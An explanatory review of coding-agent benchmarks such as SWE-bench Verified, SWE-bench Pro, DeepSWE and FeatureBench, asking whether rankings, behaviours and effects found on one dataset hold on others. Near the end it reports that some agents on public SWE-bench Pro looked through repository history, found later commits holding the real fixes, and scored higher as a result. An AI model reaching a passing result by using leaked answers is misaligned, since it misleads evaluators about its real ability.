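# Do findings about coding agents on one benchmark dataset hold on others?

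## What is concluded from coding-agent benchmarks, and from which datasets?

A coding agent is a language model together with software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Developers use these agents to fix bugs and add features in existing programs. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are collections of programming tasks whose results a computer can check. The best known is SWE-bench, released in October 2023 by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago, which has since grown into a family of related datasets. Much of what people believe about coding agents (which one is best, how they go about their work, which changes improve them) comes from measurements on these datasets. Each belief needs to be tested on other tasks, since some may hold there and others may not.

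The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the prompts and any memory of earlier steps. A configuration is one model with one scaffold and fixed settings. A benchmark score belongs to a configuration, even when a headline credits only the model. For this reason, the operators of SWE-bench keep separate leaderboards, one open to systems of any design and one where every model runs in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. The evaluation harness is separate software that sets up the tasks, starts the agent and runs the tests.

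### One task from start to finish

For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) took tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each task pairs an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) with the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that the project's developers merged to resolve it. They kept a pull request only if it changed the project's tests and at least one test failed before the change and passed after it. This filter cut about 90,000 pull requests to 2,294 tasks. The merged change is the reference solution, or gold patch, which the agent cannot see.

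One task comes from requests, a Python library for sending web requests. A user found that under Python 3.4 the library converted the byte string `b'GET'` to text but kept the `b` prefix and quotation marks, so the request returned a 404 error. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper on an early scaffold of the same name, includes in an appendix a complete attempt at this task by GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed.

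The agent received the issue text and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix. It found two files named `sessions.py` and opened the one that was not a build leftover. It searched the file for the function in the bug report, went to line 428 and inserted three lines that convert bytes to ordinary text. Then it wrote and ran a short script that sent a request with a byte-string method. After getting the status code for success, it deleted the script and submitted its patch. Researchers call the recorded sequence of actions and results a trajectory, and this one is ten commands long.

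The evaluation harness applies the agent's patch to the snapshot and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before the gold patch and passed after it, and tests in the second passed both before and after. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unresolved. This patch passed all of them, so the task counts as resolved. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves.

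The resolve rate doesn't measure whether a patch is easy to maintain or whether the agent followed its prompt. In this resolved issue, the gold patch calls a helper function that the project already had, but the agent wrote its own equivalent, which *SWE-agent* notes could make the code harder to maintain. The prompt also told the agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it, but the agent ran its script only after the edit, so it never saw the bug occur.

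### The datasets that recur

Many published findings concern SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI announced it in August 2024 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. The selection is narrow. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that 87% are bug fixes. The annotators estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Findings from SWE-bench Verified are therefore primarily about small repairs to a dozen well-known Python projects.

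SWE-bench Pro keeps SWE-bench's task format, and *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) describes its tasks as harder and drawn from a wider variety of repositories. SWE-rebench collects Python issues automatically so that its maintainers can test models on tasks newer than the models' training data. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, many of which are not repairs to a repository. In GSO and SWE-fficiency, the program already works and the agent has to make it faster.

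DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, departs further from the way SWE-bench was built. According to the research group Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source repositories and never contributed the solutions to those projects, which limits the chance that a model saw them in training. One task, quoted in the newsletter article *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, is to let users of a small programming language take every n-th element of an array.

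Three further datasets cover adding features, but what counts as adding a feature differs among them. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) describes how they were built. FEA-Bench uses pull requests that add new functions or classes, and gives the agent their names and signatures. FeatBench uses pull requests that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any, and gives no such hints. FeatureBench uses projects from which at least 100 lines of working code have been deleted, and the agent has to restore what the code did.

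| Dataset | Tasks | Languages | Kind of task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Python | GitHub issues, mostly small bug fixes | All listed tests pass |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865, of which 731 are public | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript | Harder issues and features | All listed tests pass |
| SWE-rebench | Over 21,000, and growing | Python | Automatically collected GitHub issues | All listed tests pass |
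| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | No fixed language | Jobs in a command-line environment | Tests of the final state pass |
| GSO | 102 | Python, C and others | Speeding up existing code | At least 95% of the speed of an expert's version, with correct output |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Mainly Python libraries | Speeding up a given workload | A graded score: speed-up relative to an expert's, with tests still passing |
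| DeepSWE | 113 | TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript, Rust | Long original tasks in real repositories | Hand-written checks of behaviour pass |
| FEA-Bench | 1,401 | Python | New functions and classes, with signatures supplied | Listed tests pass |
| FeatBench | 156 | Python | Features made by modifying existing functions | Listed tests pass |
| FeatureBench | 200 | Python | Restoring deleted functionality | Listed tests pass |

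The counts for the three feature datasets are the numbers of tasks that Shayanfar and colleagues ran. A new version of a benchmark can amount to a new dataset. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' own documents. It scored 44.5% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a competing model. These scores are not directly comparable, and the test set-ups may also have differed.

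Laboratories and evaluators are starting to drop the SWE-bench family from their reports. R&D World's June 2026 table still had rows for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's launch page has no SWE-bench row. Its coding table lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE v1.1, a newer dataset called FrontierCode, a set of internal database migrations, and an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reported that Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. Version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index now includes neither and takes its coding tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed", for reasons covered under the causes of falling scores. Epoch AI also tracks DeepSWE and, in *FrontierSWE (v2)*, a set of 34 tasks that each allow an agent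 up to 20 hours.

Researchers who study how agents behave have been slower to switch datasets than the companies that publish scores. Shayanfar and colleagues were still using SWE-bench Verified in the spring of 2026. The older findings therefore apply to the scores companies now publish only if they carry over to different datasets.

### Five kinds of conclusion

The simplest conclusion to draw from a benchmark is a success rate, such as an agent resolving 70% of the tasks. Success rates transfer poorly between datasets. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.2 as 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro. Both are fair measures of how often the model succeeds, but neither means much without the name of the dataset.

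A ranking, the order of several agents, can survive where the levels do not. R&D World's table has four Claude models on both datasets:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |

Every score drops by 15 to 19 points, and the order of the models does not change. This is a weak test, since the models come from one company and the datasets share a format. It also ranks only three distinct models, because Fable and Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

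The ranking of models can change between datasets when the datasets are less similar and the models come from several companies. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by 55.8% to 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but loses to it by 67.4% to 73.8% on DeepSWE v1.1. The comparison is rough because OpenAI took each model's best score at any effort setting, but settings seem unlikely to explain all of a change from 37 points ahead to 6 points behind.

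Researchers also describe how agents behave, such as how they divide their actions among searching, reading, editing and testing, or how large their patches are. Shayanfar and colleagues ran six configurations on five datasets, for a total of 14,922 runs. Their strongest configuration was Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold. On the tasks it resolved, its patches were larger than the gold patches on FeatBench but smaller on FeatureBench. Someone who studied only FeatBench might have concluded that the agent writes too much code.

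An association between an agent's behaviour and its success is a separate kind of claim. In the 2024 experiments with *SWE-agent* and GPT-4 Turbo on the full SWE-bench, the agent submitted its work in 1,589 runs, and 266 of those (17%) resolved the task. Another 630 runs reached the cost limit, at which point the scaffold collected whatever changes existed, and 20 of those (3%) resolved the task. Runs that finished before the limit succeeded more often, but this doesn't show that making an agent stop sooner would help, because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often. Such an association depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks, which differs between datasets.

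The conclusion that matters most to people who build agents is how a change affects the score. In Brand and Denain's examples, Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3% to 70.2% on SWE-bench Verified with a custom scaffold, and GPT-4o rose from 23% to 33.2% when the scaffold Agentless replaced SWE-agent. Each effect is a difference between two configurations on the same tasks. A scaffold could well gain eight or ten points because it suits small Python bug fixes, and Brand and Denain warn that scaffolds built for this benchmark may not generalise to real work.

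A ranking of agents can hold on a second dataset even when their scores or the effect of a tool do not. Suppose three agents resolve 80%, 60% and 40% of the tasks on one dataset, and 40%, 30% and 20% on another. The scores are halved, but the ranking is the same. Now suppose the best agent uses a new search tool, and would resolve only 72% on the first dataset without it. If it resolves 40% on the second dataset with or without the tool, the tool has no effect there, although the ranking is unchanged. If it would resolve 36% there without the tool, the effect falls from 8 percentage points to 4 but is still a tenth of the agent's score. Anyone who claims that the effect "holds" therefore has to specify whether they mean in percentage points or in proportion to the score.

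If every configuration kept its exact resolve rate on a new dataset, all rankings and all effects of changes would also carry over, because both are calculated from resolve rates. A stable ranking does not guarantee that resolve rates or effects stay the same. An agent's behaviour can change independently of these results. For example, an agent could run tests half as often on another dataset and still resolve the same share of tasks, and runs that include tests could still be the ones that succeed.

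### An earlier case: Java repair tools

Concern that findings on one benchmark may not hold on others predates coding agents. In the 2010s, researchers in automated program repair built tools that search for a patch to make a program's failing tests pass, mostly by rearranging or mutating existing code, and without any language model. For Java, they usually evaluated these tools on Defects4J, a dataset of 395 bugs from six open-source projects. In *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2019) counted 24 such tools and found that 22 had been evaluated on Defects4J. They asked whether the tools did as well on other datasets.

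"Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools" applied 11 tools, the only ones that could be made to run, to each of 2,141 bugs from five collections. The 23,551 attempts, each limited to two hours, took the equivalent of 314 days of computing. A bug counted as patched if at least one tool produced a change that passed the tests, whether or not the change was a correct fix.

| Collection | Bugs | Patched by at least one tool | Attempts that ended in an error |
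|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 47% | 21% |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 30% | 4% |
| IntroClassJava | 297 | 21% | 1% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 15% | 65% |
| Bears | 251 | 10% | 53% |

Each of the 11 tools did significantly better on Defects4J than on the other four datasets combined, and Durieux and colleagues concluded that the tools overfit Defects4J. The tools' ranking also changed between datasets, though the study did not aim to compare them with one another. On Defects4J, Nopol patched the most bugs, 107, while a related tool, DynaMoth, patched 74. On Bugs.jar, DynaMoth patched 124 and Nopol 72. On Bears, Nopol patched one bug and DynaMoth none, while Kali-A, a simple tool that mostly deletes or disables code, patched the most, with 15.

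Durieux and colleagues offered three explanations for the tools' better results on Defects4J. They considered it most plausible that the tools' developers had debugged their software on Defects4J, and that it broke on projects with a different layout. This fits the error rates on Bugs.jar and Bears, where more than half of all attempts crashed. It does not fit IntroClassJava, a set of short student programs on which almost nothing crashed but the tools still patched only a fifth of the bugs. The second explanation is that the makers of Defects4J removed unrelated changes from each fix, which may have made the bugs easier to repair. The third is that Defects4J may contain more bugs of the types these tools can handle. Durieux and colleagues left all three explanations for later work to test.

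## How different are the tasks in different datasets?

It is hard to test whether Defects4J contains more bugs of the types repair tools can handle unless tasks can be described independently of whether a tool solved them. Shayanfar and colleagues proposed a way to do this for coding agents, using the properties of each task's gold patch. They described 2,487 Python tasks this way and asked whether datasets with the same label contain similar changes.

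The tasks come from five datasets: SWE-bench Verified, FEA-Bench, FeatBench, FeatureBench and SWE-Gym Lite. SWE-Gym Lite is a set of 230 GitHub issues from projects outside SWE-bench, and is part of a collection meant for training agents. A language model labelled each task by its purpose. It labelled most tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite as bug fixes, and most tasks in the other three datasets as features.

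The study's 14,922 runs come from six configurations that each attempted every task once: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold, and three sizes of Qwen 3.5 in the Qwen Code scaffold. The comparison of tasks uses only the gold patches and the repositories, not these runs.

### The Spread-Novelty-Centrality profile

The profile consists of seven indicators on three axes. Spread, the first axis, covers where in the project a change falls, and has two indicators. Normalised entropy measures how evenly a patch divides its changed lines among the files it touches. If a patch touches n files, and p₁ to pₙ are the files' shares of all added and deleted lines, then

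H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

A patch to a single file has an entropy of 0 by definition. If a patch changes 90 lines in one file and 10 in another, the sum is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47. Dividing by log₂ 2, which is 1, leaves the entropy at 0.47. If the patch changes 50 lines in each file, the entropy is 1. It is also 1 for a patch split equally among ten files, so the entropy can't be used to tell how many files a patch changes.

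The other Spread indicator, radius, measures how much of the directory tree a patch reaches:

R = directories on the path to at least one changed file / all directories in the repository

Suppose a repository has 50 directories and a patch changes `src/db/query.py` and `src/web/forms.py`. The two paths include three directories (`src`, `src/db` and `src/web`), so the radius is 3/50, or 0.06. In a repository with 500 directories, the same patch would have a radius of 0.006. Radius therefore depends on the size of the project as well as on the patch.

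Novelty has a single indicator, the balance between added and deleted lines:

Novelty = added lines / (added lines + deleted lines)

A patch that only adds code scores 1, one that only deletes code scores 0, and one that replaces ten lines with ten others scores 0.5. The name is a little misleading because new comments count as much as new algorithms.

Centrality concerns the code that the patch affects. Its four indicators are all shares of a total for the whole repository:

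- Fan-in is the share of all import links between modules that lead to the modules the patch modifies.
- Fan-out is the share of import links that start from those modules.
- Churn is the share of commits in the previous 180 days that touched at least one of the same files.
- Mass is the share of the repository's code, weighted by size and branching complexity, that lies in the functions the patch modifies.

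A change with high Centrality affects code that many other parts use, that developers often edit, or that is large and complicated.

### How far apart the datasets are

To compare datasets, Shayanfar and colleagues used one number per task for each axis. Novelty was already a single number. For Centrality, they averaged the logarithms of the four indicators. For Spread, they used only the logarithm of radius, because entropy is 0 for any patch that changes only one file, and such patches make up most of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite.

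They then grouped the datasets on each axis using Scott-Knott ESD, which orders them by their average and splits them where the differences are large enough. Two groups stay separate only if the difference between them is statistically significant at the 5% level and is at least 0.2 standard deviations. The second condition matters because, with hundreds of tasks per dataset, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

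The threshold of 0.2 is still low. If two datasets had bell-shaped distributions exactly that far apart, the distributions would overlap by 92%, and a random task from the higher dataset would exceed a random task from the lower one only about 56% of the time. Two datasets that count as "different" may therefore differ only slightly on average, and many of their individual tasks could be much alike.

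The procedure sorted the five datasets into four groups on each axis, so only one pair shares a group on any given axis. That pair is different for each axis, so seven of the ten pairs differ on all three axes and the other three differ on two. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite are among the seven, although both consist mainly of bug fixes and have the same format. A finding from one may well carry over to the other, but the shared label is weak evidence that it will.

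### How construction rules shape the tasks

Many of the differences follow from how each dataset's tasks were chosen or built. FeatBench includes only changes to existing functions, so its gold patches tend to replace code as well as add it, and it falls into the same Novelty group as SWE-Gym Lite, a set of bug fixes. The other two feature datasets score higher on Novelty.

*FEA-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the reverse rule. It kept a pull request only if it added at least one function or class, if the new components made up more than a quarter of the edited lines, and if GPT-4o classified its purpose as a new feature. New components account for 68% of the edited lines in an average task, against 15% in SWE-bench Verified. The tests call these components by name, so the agent receives their signatures and docstrings (short descriptions that programmers write inside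 the code). FEA-Bench has the lowest Centrality of the three feature datasets, probably because new code has little history and few other modules import it.

*FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates tasks by deleting features from existing projects instead of starting from pull requests. Its software runs a project's tests and records which functions call which. It then picks the tests for one feature and deletes the functions they reach, except those that a sample of other tests also use. Besides the 100-line minimum, a task needs at least 10 tests that depend on the missing code. The gold patches put the deleted code back, so their Novelty is close to 1 almost regardless of what the feature does. Shayanfar and colleagues found that comments and docstrings make up 33.8% of the patches' lines, and an agent may not need to restore those to pass.

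Rules about the size of a change also make the tasks differ. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) discarded every change of ten lines or fewer. They counted 161 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, almost a third, that need only one or two lines changed. *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark in which users edit the code alongside the agent, gives averages for 25 tasks from DeepSWE.

| Dataset | Lines changed by the average gold patch | Files changed | Source |
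|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 14 | 1.2 | Li and colleagues |
| SWE-bench, full set | 38 | 1.7 | Li and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Pro | 107 | 4.1 | Deng and colleagues |
| FEA-Bench | 129 | 2.6 | Li and colleagues |
| DeepSWE, 25 selected tasks | 730 | 7.2 | *SWE-Touch* |
| FeatureBench, tasks within an existing project | 790 | 15.7 | Zhou and colleagues |

The DeepSWE figure is the least certain. The 25 tasks that *SWE-Touch* took from SWE-bench Pro average 361 lines, more than three times the average that Deng and colleagues report, so *SWE-Touch* may have favoured large changes when selecting from DeepSWE too. Even so, the averages for SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench differ more than 50-fold.

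Zhou and colleagues also checked whether FeatureBench tasks are harder because they come from different projects than SWE-bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, in the scaffold OpenHands, resolved only 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses, compared with 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified, so the difference in projects can't explain most of the gap.

Other selection effects are easier to overlook. Brand and Denain argue that SWE-bench favours small, isolated bugs because it only includes pull requests that change the project's tests. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified then removed over two-thirds of the tasks they examined, including unclearly described issues that an engineer might have resolved after asking a question.

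Practical obstacles also affect which tasks end up in a dataset. For *SWE-Compass*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to set up working environments automatically for about 50,000 pull requests and succeeded for around 2%. Thirty experts raised the share to about 8% by repairing failed set-ups by hand. Software that is hard to install is probably scarce in any dataset that depends on running tests.

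### What a gold patch leaves out

A profile of the gold patch describes the reference change but not the work of arriving at it. It omits ambiguity in the request, knowledge of the software's subject matter, and the effort of finding the right place to edit. A three-line fix in one file has an entropy of 0 even if an engineer needs a day to find the faulty line. Shayanfar and colleagues acknowledge these omissions. Two experiments give an idea of how much these omissions matter, because the researchers changed only the task description and kept the gold patch, which left the profile unchanged.

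In SWE-bench Pro, a task description can have three parts: a problem statement, a list of requirements, and the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements specify the name of the function to write, `stage_from_google_books`, and that the program must log a warning if a search returns several books. With the full description, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7%. With the problem statement alone, they resolved 8.4% and 8.2%.

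Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions with different names or behaviour. If they are right, much of the drop reflects the scoring rather than the models' ability. Zhou and colleagues also removed the function signatures from 30 FeatureBench tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex then solved one fewer task (down from 20% to 16.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro two fewer (down from 10% to 3.3%), though Zhou and colleagues describe the decline as marked.

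In the second experiment, reported in *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro with 718 requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. They found that 88% of the real requests stated only the problem, or added only incidental details such as links, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests and ran seven models on both versions in mini-SWE-agent. Every model did worse on the rewritten tasks, by 6.4 percentage points on average.

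They also removed one kind of information at a time for four of the models. For bug fixes, removing the statement of what the software should do instead had the largest effect, lowering resolve rates by 7 to 9 points. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug had no consistent effect, and neither did a casual tone. The seven models did not include the strongest at the time, which might be better at guessing what a user wants.

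Datasets vary widely in how much information they give the agent. FeatureBench descriptions average 4,818 words, compared with 195 for SWE-bench. These differences could affect the size of agents' patches, but Shayanfar and colleagues could not isolate the effect because the five datasets differ in too many other ways.

### Types of work and programming languages

All five datasets in that study consist of Python bug fixes and features. SWE-Compass is broader, with 2,000 tasks of eight types in ten languages. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested in 2025, and the table gives its scores in two scaffolds.

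| Type of task | SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing a new feature | 16.5% | 21.2% |
| Enhancing an existing feature | 32.1% | 31.7% |
| Fixing a bug | 24.5% | 24.0% |
| Restructuring code (refactoring) | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| Making code faster | 32.8% | 24.9% |
| Answering questions about code | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Writing tests | 25.0% | 28.4% |
| Configuration and deployment | 51.0% | 65.5% |

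Not all of these rows are comparable. The first four give the share of tasks resolved. When the task is to make code faster, the agent succeeds if the new version takes less than 80% of the original running time. For writing tests, the score is the share of the program's lines that the agent's tests execute. For questions about code, another language model checks the answer against a list of points. So scores of 56.8% on questions and 24.5% on bugs don't show that questions are twice as easy.

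Among the four task types with a common measure, all ten models run in SWE-agent did better at enhancing an existing feature than at implementing a new one or fixing a bug. Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 16 points higher on enhancements than on new features, though many benchmarks would group both as "features". Some models did better on new features than on bug fixes, and others did the reverse. Xu and colleagues filtered the tasks for moderate difficulty, partly by running models on them, so the scores may understate how much the types differ in ordinary work.

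Developers' use of agents varies even more. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examined 4,782 sessions of software engineers in JetBrains programming tools. The engineers asked questions about the code, planned, requested reviews and had the agent run things, switching between these activities within a session. Three public collections of long sessions showed markedly different mixes of activities, so a dataset has no single realistic mix to copy.

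Benchmarks differ in which programming languages are hardest for agents. In SWE-bench Pro, most models did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran eleven models in the OpenClaw scaffold. All eleven did worst in Go, and seven did best in Rust. GPT-5.5, for example, resolved 93.0% of the Rust tasks and 61.9% of the Go tasks. In SWE-Compass, Rust and Go were both among the harder languages, and Java, Kotlin and JavaScript were among the easier ones. In *LoLBench* (2026), which has long tasks on large software systems, the best agent resolved 32.0% of the Python tasks, and no agent resolved more than 14.3% of the tasks in Java, Go, Rust or C/C++.

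These results probably differ because each language group reflects a few particular projects, and the choice of projects and tasks matters more than the language. If Go or Rust were simply hard for language models, the results should agree better. Some groups are also very small. According to *MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, DeepSWE has 35 tasks in TypeScript and 34 each in Python and Go, but only five each in JavaScript and Rust.

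### Concentration in a few projects

Django alone supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*). Brand and Denain report that the five largest of the 12 repositories account for over 80% of the tasks and the five smallest for about 8%.

Suppose an agent resolves 90% of the Django tasks and 50% of the tasks from each of the other 11 projects. It would score 68% on SWE-bench Verified, but 53% if every project counted equally. The 15-point difference comes only from Django's large share of the tasks.

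Real differences between projects can be at least that large. In SWE-bench Pro, no model resolved more than 10% of the tasks from some repositories, while some models resolved over 50% from others. Deng and colleagues limited each repository to 100 tasks, so none can supply more than about 14% of the public set. DeepSWE averages little more than one task per repository. But newer datasets are not always more diverse. SWE-EVO, which *MemTrace* also uses, takes its 48 tasks from seven Python projects.

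Concentration also makes a dataset less informative, because tasks from one project share its layout, conventions and test suite. For example, 230 Django tasks are less informative than 230 tasks from 230 different projects. This also affects the comparison of profiles. The grouping procedure counts each task separately, so some of the differences it found between datasets may be differences between a few large projects.

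## Does an agent work differently on different datasets?

To see whether an agent adapts its way of working to the tasks it receives, Shayanfar and colleagues looked for changes in how many files the agent opens and how much code its patch touches. They restricted this analysis to the 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved in Claude Code.

They measured each patch by the number of files it changes, the number of lines it adds or deletes, and the number of functions it modifies. For each count, they calculated

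log-ratio = log₁₀ (count in the agent's patch / count in the gold patch)

A log-ratio of 0 means the two counts are equal. If the agent changes four files and the gold patch changes two, the ratio is 2 and the log-ratio is 0.30. If the agent changes two files and the gold patch changes four, the log-ratio is −0.30. Doubling and halving therefore cancel out in an average, whereas the plain ratios, 2 and 0.5, would average 1.25.

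By all three counts, the agent's patches were larger than the gold patches on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. The median log-ratios for the other three datasets were close to zero.

These differences need not come from the agent, because the ratio also depends on the gold patch. The many comments and docstrings in FeatureBench's gold patches could explain why the agent writes fewer lines there, but not why it changes fewer files and functions. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found other solutions, or that the tests may not cover everything the gold patch does. FeatBench's rule against added functions probably favours compact gold patches, so the agent's patches would look long by comparison even if its habits were unchanged.

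Studying only resolved tasks can also distort the comparison between datasets. Suppose an agent always writes small patches for easy tasks and large ones for hard tasks. If it resolves only the easy tasks on one dataset but many hard ones on another, its resolved patches will be larger on the second, even though it would treat any given task the same way. Shayanfar and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't hold difficulty constant.

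The measure of exploration was the number of files the agent read or edited, divided by the number of files in its final patch. The grouping procedure that had separated the datasets' tasks put all five datasets in one group on this measure, so the amount of exploration relative to the size of the change seems to be stable. The agent may still have opened far more files on some datasets than on others, since opening five files for a one-file patch and 50 for a ten-file patch both give a ratio of 5.

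### One scaffold on several datasets

In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 38 models in a single scaffold they built, Simple Strands Agent, and collected 153,990 trajectories. In the main experiment, 21 models attempted each task in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2 five times. The other 17 models, mostly newer, attempted DeepSWE.

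The scaffold differed slightly between models. The prompt for Claude models set a target, such as 100 tool calls, while Gemini and Grok models were only told to use tools as much as possible, because those models had responded to a numerical target by making empty calls. Some differences between model families may therefore come from the prompts. This matters less when comparing one model's behaviour on two datasets.

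Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 label every tool call by activity. The labels that matter here are editing the project's source code, running the project's own test suite, and scratch testing, which means writing or running a throwaway script to try something out. They averaged each activity's share over all runs, including those that didn't resolve the task, which avoids the problem of studying only solved tasks.

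Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both resolved 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified, but they worked differently. Opus began scratch testing early, did most of its editing in the middle of a run, and spent much of the last part running the test suite. Gemini did a lot of scratch testing for almost the whole run, edited less, and ran the test suite only near the end.

Both models used a larger share of their actions for editing and a smaller share for scratch testing on SWE-bench Pro, where they resolved 57.5% and 54.0% of tasks. Gemini's share of scratch testing fell the most. Gupta and colleagues attribute the shift to harder tasks that need more lines of code. The agents did not necessarily run fewer scratch tests in total, since a longer run can include more of them even if their share is lower. The two models remained easy to tell apart.

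### Solution distance and backtracking

Gupta and colleagues also tracked how close the code was to a working fix after each edit. For every task, they collected the patches from all the runs that resolved it, and used the gold patch if no run had. They then compared the agent's current changes with each of these known fixes:

distance = 1 − (changed lines of the known fix that the agent has reproduced / all changed lines of the known fix)

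The solution distance is the smallest of these values, so it measures how far the agent is from the nearest known fix. It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the agent has reproduced a whole fix. Extra lines don't increase the distance.

In one run on a Django task, for example, Opus 4.6 made three edits that reproduced two, four and then all eight lines of a known fix. The distance to that fix fell from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and then 0. After the first edit, however, the agent had also reproduced two of the six lines of a shorter fix. That fix was nearer, so the solution distance at that point was 0.67.

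Backtracking is an edit that increases the distance. In another Django task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a 12-line fix exactly with its first edit, then replaced it with code that shared only one line with the fix. The distance rose from 0 to 0.92, and the run ended without resolving the task. Backtracking isn't always a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro once undid a correct fix to see how the original code behaved, found a second bug in the same file, and fixed both.

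The measure compares text, so a correct fix written differently from every known fix looks distant until the end. Gupta and colleagues handle this by adding each successful run's patch to the known fixes. They also checked the results against a separate count of commands that undo changes, which gave figures similar to the measure's. On SWE-bench Verified, the count gave 14.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.7% for Opus 4.6.

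The table shows two statistics for resolved runs. The backtracking rate is the share of distance-changing edits that increased the distance. The arrival point is how far through a run the average distance first drops to 0.1.

| Model | Backtracking, Verified | Backtracking, Pro | Arrival, Verified | Arrival, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 2.7% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 1.7% | 89% | 89% |
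| Grok 4.2 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 0.4% | 79% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.3% | 0.8% | 47% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 5.6% | 2.7% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.8% | 1.1% | 84% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 79% | 89% |

Backtracking was lower on SWE-bench Pro for all 22 models with figures for both datasets. It was also low on DeepSWE, where Opus 4.8 had a rate of 1.2% and none of the 17 models exceeded 2.0%.

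Much of the drop in backtracking rate on harder tasks could come from patches that take more edits to write, so the drop doesn't show that agents are more decisive on those tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the whole patch in a single edit in 70% and 77% of runs. If an agent undoes and redoes such an edit, one of its three edits is backtracking, a rate of 33%. If a patch takes ten edits and the agent undoes and redoes one of them, the rate is one in 12, or 8%, although the agent has changed its mind once in both cases. Gupta and colleagues give a related explanation, that agents usually edit one file at a time and so rarely undo a large part of a big patch.

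A flaw in the public version of SWE-bench Pro may also have contributed. Its repositories still contained later commits, including the real fixes, and some agents came across them while looking through the project's history. When Gupta and colleagues removed those commits, Opus 4.6's resolve rate fell from 57.5% to 50.6%. The backtracking figures come from runs where the commits were still present, so some agents may have backtracked less because they had already seen the fix.

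Some descriptions of behaviour can't be tested on another dataset because they have no meaning there. Solution distance could not be calculated for Terminal-Bench 2, because its tasks don't come with gold patches in a comparable form. The labels for phases of work also had to change, with setting up the environment and building software added and the search for the faulty code dropped.

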